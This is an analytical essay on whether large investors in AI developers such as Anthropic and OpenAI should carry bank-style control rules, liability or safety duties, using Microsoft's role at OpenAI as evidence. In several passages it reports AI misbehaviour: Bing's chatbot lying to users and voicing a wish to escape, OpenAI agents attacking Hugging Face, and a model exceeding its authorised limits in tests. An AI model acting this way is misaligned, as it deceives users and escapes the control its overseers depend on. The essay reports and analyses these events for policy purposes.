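The Fed permits smaller business ties as an investor's stake in a bank grows. An investor with 6% of the votes could supply services worth 9% of the bank's expenses, but one with 16% would have to stay below 2%. The Fed originally meant to count ties that were important to the investor too. It dropped this idea because a contract that matters only to the investor gives it a motive to interfere but not the means. By that reasoning, Microsoft's power over OpenAI depends much more on how much OpenAI needs Microsoft than on the large share of Microsoft's revenue that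 comes from OpenAI.

The Fed also presumes that an investor controls a company once it holds one third of the total equity, whether or not the shares carry votes, because managers listen to a large shareholder whose money they may need again and whose departure would alarm other investors. This applies even when someone else holds a majority of the votes, so under bank rules Amazon wouldn't be exempt just because Anthropic's founders have 50.1% of the general votes.

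A company that controls a bank must submit to inspections, meet capital requirements and limit its other businesses and its dealings with the bank. US law has long aimed to keep commercial companies from controlling banks at all. Applying these rules strictly to AI might bar a cloud provider from selling chips to an AI developer it controls, which would undo most current partnerships.

### Votes and capital give opposite answers

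In the European Union, anyone who wants a "qualifying holding" in a bank must first notify the supervisor. A holding qualifies if it includes at least 10% of the bank's capital or votes, or if it is smaller but brings significant influence. The investor must notify the supervisor again before reaching 20%, 30% or 50%. The supervisor examines the buyer's reputation and finances, the managers it would appoint, and whether the bank could still meet its own obligations. It can refuse the purchase, and the authorities can later suspend the votes of an owner who endangers the bank's sound management.

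Amazon and Google get different answers from the two systems:

| Test | Amazon at Anthropic | Google at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Fed steps, starting at 5% of votes | Not covered, with no general vote | Not covered, with no general vote |
| Fed total-equity test, from one third | Not covered at 14.7%, or at 23.8% if all its notes converted | Not covered at 13.7% |
| EU rule, from 10% of capital or votes | Covered | Covered |

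If the same shares carried ordinary votes, the answer under American rules would probably change for Amazon. Its stake would be past the 10% step, where business ties must stay below 5%. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, or about $11 billion a year if spread evenly. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, and 48% of it came through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Ties of that size would be well over the 5% limit.

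The Fed also might not accept that Amazon has no votes. It generally counts non-voting shares that can become voting shares if the holder can convert them itself or sell a large block to one ordinary buyer. Amazon's Class N stock gains votes when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. If one buyer may take the whole block, the Fed could treat Amazon as already holding about a fifth of the Class A shares, and would then presume control because of the supply contract.

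For AI developers, capital seems a better measure than votes, because counting votes would let a developer exempt its most powerful investors by giving them non-voting stock. But capital alone would miss a supplier that owned no shares, which is reportedly xAI's position at Anthropic, and would include a passive fund that reached 10%. The Federal Reserve partly addresses this problem for banks. Even outside its usual thresholds, it may object to business relationships that are hard to replace and necessary for core functions. Supplying computing power for training fits that description well.

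A legislature could therefore count shares and convertible notes together, and separately measure how much of a developer's training computing power one company supplies. A holder of 5% of capital might have to tell a regulator what information and consultation rights it has. At 10%, it might need approval. A company that holds 25%, or supplies half of the computing power used for training, might have to help pay for safety work. These thresholds are only illustrations, because banking law provides no evidence about where to set them for AI.

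Approval would also achieve little if the regulator applied only the tests that bank supervisors use. Amazon is rich and has experienced managers, so it would probably pass. It would be more useful to ask whether Amazon's contracts penalize Anthropic for delaying a model.

### A source of financial strength

A US bank holding company must be able to give its bank financial help in a crisis, a duty known as being a "source of strength". The Fed had tried to enforce this duty for years, but in 1990 an appeals court held that it couldn't order the Texas company MCorp to put money into its failing banks. The Supreme Court overturned that decision on procedural grounds, and Congress wrote the duty into law in 2010.

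Amazon already finances Anthropic's growth. NDTV Profit reports that it will provide up to $15 billion in instalments as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. A source-of-strength duty would apply when a developer was short of cash and might cut its security staff or release a model early for the sales. Its large holders would then have to pay for a year of security and testing. If that cost $2 billion, Amazon's share at 14.7% would be $294 million.

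Under the present contract, Anthropic would instead have to pay Amazon in a crisis. It must cover any shortfall in its promised spending, even if it doesn't need the computers, and can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the agreement.

The analogy to banking works less well for a well-funded developer. A bank can fail because it lacks cash, and its owner can fix that by providing some. But a developer with plenty of money can still release a dangerous model. A source-of-strength duty would be most useful if a developer went bankrupt and someone had to protect its models from theft.

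### Harm that a developer can't pay for

A large enough accident would exhaust any developer's money. Anthropic's listing and private placement raised about $107 billion, so even if it had spent none of that, it could pay only about a ninth of a $1 trillion claim. Insurance would add little. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, which is 0.03% of $1 trillion, although one of the newspaper's sources put the amount much lower.

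Victims might also have to share a bankrupt developer's remaining assets with its investors. Suppose Anthropic went bankrupt with $100 billion, owing $1 trillion to victims and $800 billion to the companies it had promised to buy computing power from. If all of them ranked equally, the victims would get about $56 billion and the suppliers about $44 billion. The suppliers' real claims would be smaller, since they could rent the computers to someone else. Still, a law could require any supplier with a large stake, such as Amazon, to wait until the victims were paid in full, which would cost the supplier nothing unless the developer failed.

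*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses nuclear power as a model for frontier AI because both could cause more harm than their industries could pay for. According to the paper, the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits liability for a nuclear accident to the insurance available to the industry. Victims can expect quick payment up to that limit, but the damage could exceed it. Today each operator buys its own insurance, and if that runs out, the owners of all American reactors contribute to a shared fund. Together, the insurance and the fund provide around $16 billion.

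A shared fund would give AI developers a reason to care about one another's safety. It would also make careful companies pay for careless ones, unless contributions depended on each company's risk. Kierans and colleagues propose more modest measures, such as better safety records and perhaps certification by a federal body, which would apply to developers rather than shareholders. They also note that a liability cap can encourage companies to adopt strict standards voluntarily. But a cap low enough to attract developers could leave victims with most of the loss, which supporters of owner liability want to avoid.

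Some disasters would leave nobody to sue. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes too large to compensate. A developer would then pay for part of the risk before the worst happened, but its owners would bear the cost only through the value of their shares.

### Making shareholders pay for the excess

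In 1991 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed ending shareholders' limited liability for torts, which are wrongs such as negligence for which victims can claim damages. Under the rule, as they restate it in *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*, shareholders would pay any damages above the company's net worth in proportion to their holdings. Ordinary lenders could not collect from shareholders this way because, unlike accident victims, they can negotiate terms with the company in advance.

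The calculation is simple:

shareholder's payment = harm the developer and its insurers can't cover × shareholder's share of the company

If $1 trillion remained unpaid, Amazon would owe 14.7% of it, or $147 billion, and Google would owe $137 billion. Amazon would also lose its stake, which was worth about the same amount. The payment would be roughly 5% of Amazon's market value, or seven quarters of profit at its latest rate, so the company could probably afford it. A pension fund with a 0.01% stake would owe $100 million. At Anthropic's listing price, a person with $1,000 of shares would owe a little over $900.

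Because each shareholder would owe only its own fraction, none would have to worry about how rich the others were. This removes one of the usual arguments for limited liability. It also means victims wouldn't collect everything. Anthropic's founders, with about 13% of the shares, would owe around $130 billion, but much of their wealth is presumably in the company that would have just failed.

The rule would give Amazon more reason to be cautious. Suppose again that a month's suspension of training would cost Amazon $7 billion on its $140 billion stake, but that an accident would destroy Anthropic and leave $1 trillion in damages unpaid. With limited liability, Amazon would lose $140 billion in the accident, so the suspension would be worth its cost only if it cut the probability of an accident by at least 5 percentage points. With pro rata liability, Amazon would lose $287 billion, and a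 cut of 2.4 points would be enough.

For all of Anthropic's owners and the victims together, the break-even point is also 2.4 points. Amazon would bear 14.7% of the cost of the delay and 14.7% of the cost of the accident, so its interests would match theirs. (This leaves out people who would benefit from getting the model sooner.)

Amazon's convertible notes show one way around the rule. If Amazon converted all its notes, it would own 23.8% and be liable for $238 billion. If it kept some as notes, it would avoid $91 billion of that liability and still gain from a rise in the share price. A workable rule would have to treat such notes as shares.

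The law professor Joseph Grundfest argued in 1992 that investors would avoid shareholder liability by trading. Shareholders with money to lose would sell to funds that had few other assets or were beyond the reach of US courts. The sellers could still profit from the shares through derivatives, contracts whose value follows the share price. Victims would find nobody worth suing, and because the new owners didn't expect to pay, the share price wouldn't reflect the danger.

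Hansmann and Kraakman disputed Grundfest's objection, arguing that evasion costs money and that a legislature could impose the liability on whoever really gains or loses from the shares. Their answer is fairly convincing for Amazon, which can't sell yet and would attract attention if it moved a seventh of Anthropic to an offshore fund. Grundfest's objection is stronger for thousands of smaller holders. Another law professor, Janet Cooper Alexander, argued that American states lack the power to impose such a rule on shareholders elsewhere, so the rule would require a federal law.

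In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki proposes making a company's controllers pay for the harm it causes, whether or not they own shares. Whoever had control at the time of the wrongful act would be liable, so nobody could escape by selling before the harm appeared. Victims could usually bring one lawsuit rather than thousands. At Anthropic, the liable controllers would probably be the founders, and Amazon would owe nothing unless it had actually controlled the decision. LoPucki contrasts his rule with Nina Mendelson's earlier proposal, which bases liability on the capacity to control. Her approach gives a powerful owner less reason to stay passive, but makes it harder to know in advance who would have to pay.

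Defenders of limited liability argue that it leaves few victims uncompensated, since large companies rarely fail to pay for the harm they do. That is a reasonable objection to abolishing limited liability everywhere, but this record is little guide to whether a company could pay for a $1 trillion accident, because no company has yet caused one.

Under a compromise that lasted from the 1860s until the 1930s, shareholders of a failed American national bank could be required to pay up to the face value of their shares a second time. Receivers collected only about half of what they demanded, but many shareholders did pay. If liability were similarly capped at the amount invested, Amazon could owe up to $13 billion. That is far too little to compensate the victims in the example, but enough for Amazon's directors to ask about the risk before investing more.

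### BHP and the Samarco dam

Courts already make some owners pay for harm caused by the companies they own. In November 2015 the Fundão dam in Brazil collapsed, killing 19 people and sending a wave of mining waste down the Doce River. The dam belonged to Samarco, which the mining companies BHP and Vale owned equally.

In November 2025, ten years after the Mariana dam collapsed, the High Court in London held BHP liable. It applied Brazilian law, under which those directly or indirectly responsible for a polluting activity must pay for the damage even if they weren't careless. The court also found BHP at fault. According to O Dia's *Justiça inglesa nega novo recurso de mineradora sobre caso Mariana* (2026), the judgment treated BHP as having operated the dam and known about the risks before the collapse.

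The High Court refused BHP permission to appeal in January 2026, and the Court of Appeal also refused on 6 May, finding "ample evidence" for the earlier conclusions, as Malay Mail's *UK court blocks BHP appeal over 2015 Brazil dam collapse liability* (2026) reports. O Dia describes this as the last ordinary route of appeal.

The damages are still undecided. De Paoli and Trivedi (2026), in *Private Credit Investors Clash Over £36 Billion BHP Dam Collapse Litigation*, put the claim at £36 billion. It has more than 600,000 claimants, according to Business Day's *BHP legal woes deepen after UK high court ruling* (2025). BHP argues that the case duplicates a $31.7 billion settlement in Brazil, and expects about 40% of the individual claimants to drop out because they have already accepted compensation there. The next trial should begin in April 2027. Brasil 247's *Justiça inglesa barra recurso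 da BHP sobre Mariana* reports that BHP doesn't expect any later trials on damages to finish until after 2030, and people harmed by an AI developer could face a similar wait.

BHP was also a much easier owner to sue than Amazon would be. It owned half of Samarco, and the court found that it helped to run the dam. Amazon has neither a board seat nor an observer at Anthropic, and Data Center Dynamics' *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic* reports the same of Google. The judgment therefore gives little reason to think a court would hold either company liable today.

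The Brazilian statute is more useful as a model for new law. If a holder could be liable without being careless, it couldn't protect itself just by asking no questions, as *Bestfoods* and *Vedanta* may encourage owners to do. But Amazon would need to know when it became "indirectly responsible" for a model. Thresholds like the Fed's could make this clear, but they would let some influential holders stay just below them.

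### A fiduciary duty to the public

A fiduciary duty could affect a decision before anyone was hurt, if somebody could enforce it, whereas liability gives victims a claim after an accident. OpenAI declared in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". This commitment by the developer didn't make Microsoft, which invested the following year, a fiduciary for anyone outside its own company.

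It is hard to say who would be owed such a duty. A patient might want a model released quickly because it could help find a treatment, while a hospital might want a delay because the same model could help someone attack its computers. Amazon couldn't put both first. If every member of the public could sue, it might face lawsuits whether it supported or opposed the release.

A duty to the developer's mission would be somewhat clearer. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have the right to sue a large holder that worked against that purpose. State attorneys general could also have that right, since they enforce charities' purposes and already negotiated OpenAI's safety conditions. They could bring one case on everyone's behalf, though an elected attorney general might choose cases for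 political reasons.

The holder's directors must still consider their own shareholders. At Amazon, for example, they generally can't sacrifice profits just to help strangers, but they must obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable. An express legal duty would therefore take priority over profit, while a vague duty to benefit humanity would leave them guessing how much profit to give up. Pension trustees would face a harder conflict because ERISA requires them to act solely for their members, so Congress would have to say which duty came first.

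Full loyalty to Anthropic's mission would also interfere with ordinary business. A fiduciary usually can't compete with its beneficiary or profit from the relationship without consent. Google does both, because it trains Gemini and sells computing power to Anthropic. A narrower rule would be easier to follow. It would bar a large holder from using its position to weaken a safety measure, and require it to report a serious danger it learns about. A statute could set out these specific duties, with penalties a regulator could enforce. It wouldn't need the word "fiduciary", which seems to add more uncertainty than protection.

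### How investors might respond

Heavier duties would make investment in AI developers more expensive. If investors expected a 0.1% chance each year of an accident that left $1 trillion unpaid, the expected cost under pro rata liability would be $1 billion a year, or about 0.1% of Anthropic's value at its listing. Investors might accept that for a slightly higher return. At a 2% chance, it would be $20 billion a year, and Anthropic would find it much harder to raise money.

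Supporters would say the rule should work this way, because strangers currently bear that risk without compensation. But nobody knows whether 0.1% or 2% is closer to the truth, so cautious investors might leave even if the real risk was low. The companies that opposed the Fed's low thresholds made a similar point about start-ups. A legislature could reduce the problem by exempting developers too small to train frontier models.

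Investors would also arrange their holdings to stay below the thresholds. Congress added the controlling-influence test to banking law in 1970 because companies could structure their investments to avoid the fixed limits. Google's 14.99% cap at Anthropic looks like an effort to stay below a 15% line, though this is a guess. Several small steps help, because crossing each one adds fewer duties. The Federal Reserve also makes it harder for companies to escape its control rules by selling shares. It generally presumes that a company that controlled a bank in the past two years still does if it keeps 15% of any class of voting shares.

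Offshore holders pose a different problem because a court may be unable to collect from them. When foreign banks asked the Fed for a gentler test, it refused because the law doesn't distinguish between foreign and American owners. A country could go further and forbid its AI developers to accept a large investor without approval. It would then need a suitable penalty for investors that broke the rules later. Suspending votes works in European banking but would not affect a holder of Class N shares. A regulator could instead suspend the holder's access to information or order it to sell. Data Center Dynamics reports that the US Justice Department proposed making Google sell its AI stakes on competition grounds, but later dropped the idea.

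Owner liability could also make investors too cautious. For example, a model might earn its owners $20 billion, bring its users another $100 billion in benefits that the owners couldn't charge for, and have an expected harm of $30 billion. Society would expect to gain $90 billion from its release. But if the owners had to pay for all the harm, they would expect to lose $10 billion and might try to stop the release. A cap on liability would reduce this problem, though it would also weaken the owners' incentive to prevent the largest accidents.

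Duties that grow with influence could lead investors to give up some of that influence. Amazon might surrender a right to advance notice of a release if keeping it brought the company closer to a threshold for heavier duties. This would be a loss if Amazon would have used the notice to warn of a danger, but a gain if it would have pressed for an earlier launch. To avoid discouraging oversight, a legislature could exclude access to safety information when measuring influence, and count only powers to direct or block decisions and the developer's dependence on the investor's money and computers.

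## Whether large holders can change safety decisions, and which way they push

Legal duties that grow with a holder's influence will make AI safer only if large holders can change a developer's safety decisions and would use that power to make it more careful. Most of the evidence concerns Microsoft and OpenAI, because Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins went to trial in 2026 and executives had to testify about dealings that would normally have stayed private. No trial has exposed Amazon's or Google's dealings with Anthropic in similar detail.

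### Microsoft and the return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had no vote on the decision, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had no warning of it, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He thought the directors should have contacted their largest investor first, and said he couldn't get a clear explanation from them afterwards.

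Microsoft could put pressure on the board by withdrawing the computers it supplied to OpenAI or by hiring OpenAI's staff. Altman had once told an interviewer that losing the computers would leave OpenAI's work "effectively paralyzed". The reported testimony doesn't mention any threat to cut them off, but Microsoft did offer jobs. The American Bazaar reports that within a day Microsoft had a plan to bring OpenAI's executives and much of its staff into an organisation it would control. Nadella said he wanted to "hang on to the band" and to stop Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman from starting a new company or joining a competitor.

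Employees then threatened to resign in large numbers, and Altman returned four days after his dismissal. Microsoft had promised positions to all of them, which made the threat much easier to believe, because they could resign and still have a salary and the same colleagues. They also had money at stake in Altman's return. Investors had been planning to buy shares from employees, and some began to pull out after the dismissal. The sale went ahead in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

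The staff might have forced the board to retreat without Microsoft's help. Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, according to Law360's *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, but he also said he needed to be the adult in the room and help Altman return. The two statements are compatible, because Microsoft could make refusing very damaging for the board without demanding anything.

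Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman resigned. The jury saw text messages in which Nadella and Altman discussed new board members. Microsoft was an investor with no right to choose OpenAI's directors, who would supervise Altman. The messages show that Altman consulted Microsoft, but not that Microsoft got the directors it wanted.

This is strong evidence that a large holder can help overturn a board's decision without any votes. It is weaker evidence about safety decisions, because an independent review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Microsoft's motive seems to have been mainly commercial. Nadella testified that a mass departure would have been bad for OpenAI "and obviously bad for Microsoft". But he was defending his company in court more than two years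 later, so his testimony is weaker evidence of Microsoft's motives than of its actions.

### The joint safety board

The directors' distrust of Altman was partly about safety, because they believed he had misinformed them about reviews by the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI ran together. According to Microsoft's paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit (Microsoft, 2023), the companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review, either before a model's first release or before its use in a product. Staff documented how they had looked for, measured and reduced risks, including by trying to make the model misbehave. The board reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4, and Microsoft then reviewed its own products separately.

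Microsoft therefore had a regular opportunity to raise safety concerns before a release, which is more than most proposals for investor duties would guarantee. It is unclear whether Microsoft's representatives could block a release that OpenAI wanted.

Microsoft was responsible for the best-known failure of the process. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a DeepLearning.AI summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval and that Altman didn't tell OpenAI's directors. In the winter of 2022, he had also told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

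Users in India appear to have come across the chatbot months before it became famous, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, "based on earlier models", but this doesn't identify the model people were using two years later. In 2024 The New York Times reported that Microsoft had first denied, then acknowledged, using an early version of GPT-4 in small tests before the joint board reviewed it.

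Microsoft also moved faster than OpenAI wanted when it publicly launched the chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023. OpenAI had warned that reducing the strange and inaccurate answers might take time, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by TechYes. Within days the chatbot was insulting users and lying to them, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape. Microsoft quickly restricted it, then spent months restoring long conversations.

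In both cases the investor was less cautious than the developer or the joint board. The evidence is mostly second-hand, but the accounts are consistent. They also suggest that Microsoft was in a hurry because it had a search engine to promote and wanted to catch up with Google. A passive investor with the same number of shares would not have had a chatbot to launch, so it would not have had the same reason to hurry.

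OpenAI may have avoided reviews too. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reports that an expert witness called such conduct unacceptable, but the lawyer had asked him to assume the claims were true, so his answer doesn't show that they were.

The two unapproved enhancements are the only sign here that the joint board held anything back. They could be a real success for shared oversight, but we would need to know how Microsoft's representatives voted to judge whether Microsoft deserved any credit.

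It is also unclear whether the board still exists. Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes an internal review of every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI service. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets capability thresholds for several dangers, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Under OpenAI's own procedure, an internal group assesses a model's risks, and Altman or someone acting for him decides whether it is safe enough to release. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision.

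Microsoft can still refuse to sell a model it considers dangerous. It remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner under the agreement OpenAI (2026) announced in April, so a refusal would reduce OpenAI's sales and attract attention. But OpenAI could keep offering the model through ChatGPT.

### The claim against Microsoft in Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit, left its board in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI. In his 2024 lawsuit he argued that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, and he later added Microsoft as a defendant. GeekWire describes the claim against Microsoft as aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust, which means knowingly helping others misuse assets meant for charity. According to Fortune (2026), Musk wanted $150 billion in damages to go to a charitable trust and asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure.

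On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Elon Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it immediately and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose or whether Microsoft had helped it to do so. Microsoft's statement welcomed the dismissal of the claims "as untimely". If a charity's donor or an attorney general sued another investor in time, that investor couldn't cite this case as a ruling that Microsoft had done nothing wrong.

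The testimony is more useful than the verdict. Nadella said Microsoft's support had been commercial from the start, according to Quartz (2026). Microsoft had given OpenAI cheap computing power early on and expected promotional benefits in return. It later invested about $13 billion, and an executive testified that it had spent more than $100 billion on the whole partnership, the Miami Herald reports. Much of the difference presumably went on data centres. If so, a duty based only on what Microsoft paid for its stake would ignore most of the money that ties it to OpenAI.

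In recorded testimony, another executive put Microsoft's total revenue from the relationship at about $9.5 billion. That figure must be older or narrower than the $10 billion Microsoft later took in from OpenAI in a single quarter.

Musk's lawyer also asked about an interview in which Nadella described Microsoft as "below them, above them and around them". Nadella replied that he had been talking about technology, and that Microsoft would still have had a position in AI if OpenAI had collapsed. Microsoft looks nearly as strong under this explanation, because its rights to OpenAI's technology meant it had less to lose from a dispute.

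The trial revealed little about how Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI works now. The judge excluded most questions about OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation, including the role of the attorneys general who negotiated its safety conditions. Microsoft's behaviour in 2023 may therefore be a poor guide to what it could do under those conditions.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI called the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot", according to Financial Express' *'Insider risks'*. The company paused some of its training in August and again in September. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

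Nobody outside these companies knows whether an investor asked for any of this or argued against it. The pauses show that OpenAI could stop some work that earned its investors money, but not whether those investors would tolerate a stop of six months or a year.

Microsoft's public comments were partly advertising. When the company reported its results for the quarter to June, Nadella cited the Hugging Face incident as a reason not to rely on a single AI model. Finance.ua's *Глава Microsoft попередив про ризики залежності від OpenAI та Anthropic*, which relays a TechCrunch report, notes that he was also promoting Microsoft's own models and a catalogue of more than 11,000 models. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest corporate shareholder, but it could use OpenAI's accident to sell customers an alternative.

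On 10 October Nadella published a longer set of recommendations. He wrote that companies should assume a model is compromised from the start and make sure an authorised person can shut it down mid-task. The Indian Express' *Satya Nadella’s AI safety plan* (2026) also lists independent audits, prompt disclosure of incidents and tamper-proof records of what a model does. These ideas are sensible, and OpenAI would have to change some of its practices if customers insisted on them.

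But Nadella was mainly advising companies that use AI. NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI* reports no demand that OpenAI act by a certain date, and no warning of what Microsoft would do if OpenAI refused. Microsoft may have made such demands privately. If it didn't, its public position was closer to advising AI users to take precautions than to pressing OpenAI, which it partly owns, to make its models safer.

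In September, The Next Web reported that Nvidia, which held shares in OpenAI, had confirmed a $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked. If Nvidia owned 3% of OpenAI, and OpenAI paid Hugging Face $100 million in compensation, Nvidia would receive $100 million as Hugging Face's owner and lose about $3 million through its OpenAI shares. It would therefore have a good reason to ask for compensation. But Nvidia also sells chips to OpenAI and might not want to upset a customer that spends far more than $100 million.

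It is unclear whether Nvidia used the purchase to press for better containment of test agents, or whether Amazon or SoftBank asked OpenAI for anything. Public silence would be weak evidence that they made no requests, because large investors can speak to a chief executive privately.

Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department over limits on the use of its models could be a better test of investors' attitudes. Keeping the limits put sales at risk, so an investor who supported them would have been supporting a costly safety decision. But a public statement in Anthropic's favour wouldn't be enough to show that an investor supported the limits. Amazon, for example, resells Anthropic's models and could object to government pressure on a supplier while privately wanting it to compromise. The test depends on whether investors told Anthropic's managers to keep the limits or relax them, and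 those conversations aren't public.

### What a six-month delay would cost

Because there is so little evidence, the table compares what each kind of holder would gain or lose from more caution, using the example of OpenAI delaying its next major model by six months to fix a safety problem. Microsoft owned 24% of OpenAI in September 2026, and OpenAI was worth about $852 billion at the time of the trial. The other figures in the table are assumptions.

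| Effect on Microsoft | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Its OpenAI shares fall in value | The delay lowers OpenAI's value by 10% | $20.4 billion |
| OpenAI pays it less for cloud services and as a share of sales | Payments of $10 billion a quarter fall by a fifth for two quarters | $4 billion |
| It sells more of its own and other companies' models | Some of OpenAI's customers switch | A gain of $1 billion |
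| Total | | About $23 billion |

This cost is about two-thirds of the $35.8 billion profit that Microsoft made in the quarter to June 2026. But most of the cost depends on how far OpenAI's value would fall, which is very uncertain. If investors expected the model to earn nearly as much six months later, the fall might be 2% and the total cost about $7 billion. The $4 billion is also revenue, not profit, and Microsoft could rent some of the idle computers to other customers.

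A diversified fund doesn't sell cloud services or models, and it owns shares in most of the companies that might gain from OpenAI's delay. If it owned 0.01% of every company, a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost it about $8.5 million, plus its small share of Microsoft's losses. If half of OpenAI's lost value moved to competitors, the fund would recover roughly half of that $8.5 million. Microsoft would recover only the value that moved to Microsoft or to another company it held shares in. The fund would also benefit if the delay prevented damage to the rest of its portfolio, which is the universal-owner argument.

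Strategic investors with stakes in more than one developer could want caution at one and speed at another. Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic and roughly 5% of OpenAI. If a delay at OpenAI moved $100 billion of value to Anthropic, Amazon would lose $5 billion on one stake and gain $14.7 billion on the other, for a net gain of $9.7 billion, so it might favor further testing at OpenAI. A delay at Anthropic that moved the same amount to OpenAI would cost Amazon $9.7 billion.

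A regulator who saw Amazon urge caution at OpenAI therefore couldn't assume that Amazon would do the same at Anthropic. A better test of an investor's commitment to safety is whether it supports a delay at the developer where it has the most to lose.

Long supply contracts give cloud providers reasons both to support and to oppose safety delays. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft should therefore want OpenAI to avoid ruinous accidents, but OpenAI can pay that much only if its sales grow quickly, and delaying a release would slow that growth.

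### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to give up their social commitments over time. Their argument assumes that shareholders care about harm, but only as far as they feel responsible for it.

Suppose a woman with 1,000 shares would give up $100,000 rather than personally cause serious pollution. A bidder who plans to make the company more profitable by polluting offers to buy it for $5 a share above the market price. If the decision were hers alone, she would turn down the extra $5,000. But if her shares have only a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, she feels responsible for just $10 worth of harm and accepts. If most shareholders reason as she does, the bidder wins. Managers who want to keep their jobs can anticipate this, so they may start polluting before anyone makes an offer.

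The usual defence is to give shareholders less power, as both OpenAI and Anthropic have done. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that the greater threat comes from "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who also have a large claim on future profits. An unhappy ordinary shareholder can sell, which does little immediate harm, but the company may soon fail if its engineers leave or a supplier cuts off its computing power.

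Paying these groups in shares also changes how much risk they want to take. A supplier owed cash wants a stable customer, because it gets no more than its bill if the customer's gamble succeeds and may go unpaid if it fails. A supplier with shares can make a great deal if the gamble succeeds. Young companies pay in shares because they have little cash, so the people they depend on most tend to acquire the strongest interest in their growth.

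The chapter suggests some remedies and describes their weaknesses. A developer could give employees more shares if it met its safety goals, but someone would have to measure safety, and a board that had already drifted from the mission might measure it generously. Rewards that arrive after three years would also do little about a danger twenty years away. Another option is a loan that converts into shares if the developer abandons its mission. Profit-seeking investors would then have a reason to protect the mission, because the conversion would reduce their stakes, but few lenders would accept a low return for the sake of AI safety.

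The events of November 2023 give this theory only limited support. A board that didn't answer to shareholders gave way to employees and a supplier, which fits the theory well, but the chapter uses the same episode to develop the theory and describes its account of what happened as speculation. Employees may also have acted out of loyalty to Altman or anger at a board that wouldn't explain itself. OpenAI's suppliers and employees had even more money at stake in 2026, when the company paused training and shelved a model. Those decisions would be surprising if drift were as hard to resist as the chapter suggests, unless OpenAI made them mainly because it feared regulators or another attack.

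A defender of large holders could reply that they lose the most from a disaster. A venture fund may hope to sell before anything goes wrong, but Microsoft can't quickly sell its $200 billion stake in OpenAI and has built data centres to serve the company. Microsoft should therefore care about OpenAI's safety for years to come.

A holder with a large AI business of its own may be more careful than one that has only shares to lose, because a disaster could also lead to restrictions on that business. Suppose a disaster would wipe out Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and two years of payments from it, about $284 billion in total. A delay that cost Microsoft $23 billion would pay for itself if it made the disaster at least eight percentage points less likely. If the disaster also led to restrictions that cost Microsoft's other businesses $500 billion, a reduction of three percentage points would be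 enough.

However, even three percentage points would be a large reduction from one delay. A delay that lowered the risk from 2% to 1% could save a great many lives and still be a bad investment for Microsoft.

Timing also weakens the reply. Microsoft's share price fell as soon as news of Altman's dismissal came out, whereas the benefit of a safer model might never be visible. Microsoft's response to problems with Bing suggests that it reacts quickly to public, embarrassing harm, but it reacted after the launch. Large holders are probably most useful against accidents that would damage them soon and obviously. They are a weaker safeguard against unlikely disasters that would mostly harm people unconnected with the company.

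### Evidence that would settle the question

The known cases are a biased sample, because the public hears about an investor's influence when a board collapses, someone sues or a former director talks to a journalist. If Microsoft had asked for an extra month of testing, or for a launch a month earlier, and OpenAI had agreed, there would have been nothing to report. There could be dozens of unreported examples in either direction, so Bing and November 2023 are not enough evidence that large holders always push for speed.

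Some of the missing evidence probably exists in writing:

- The Deployment Safety Board's minutes would show which models it delayed, and whether Microsoft's or OpenAI's representatives raised the objections.
- Messages between OpenAI and its investors from July to October 2026 would show whether anyone asked for the pauses, resisted them or tried to shorten them.
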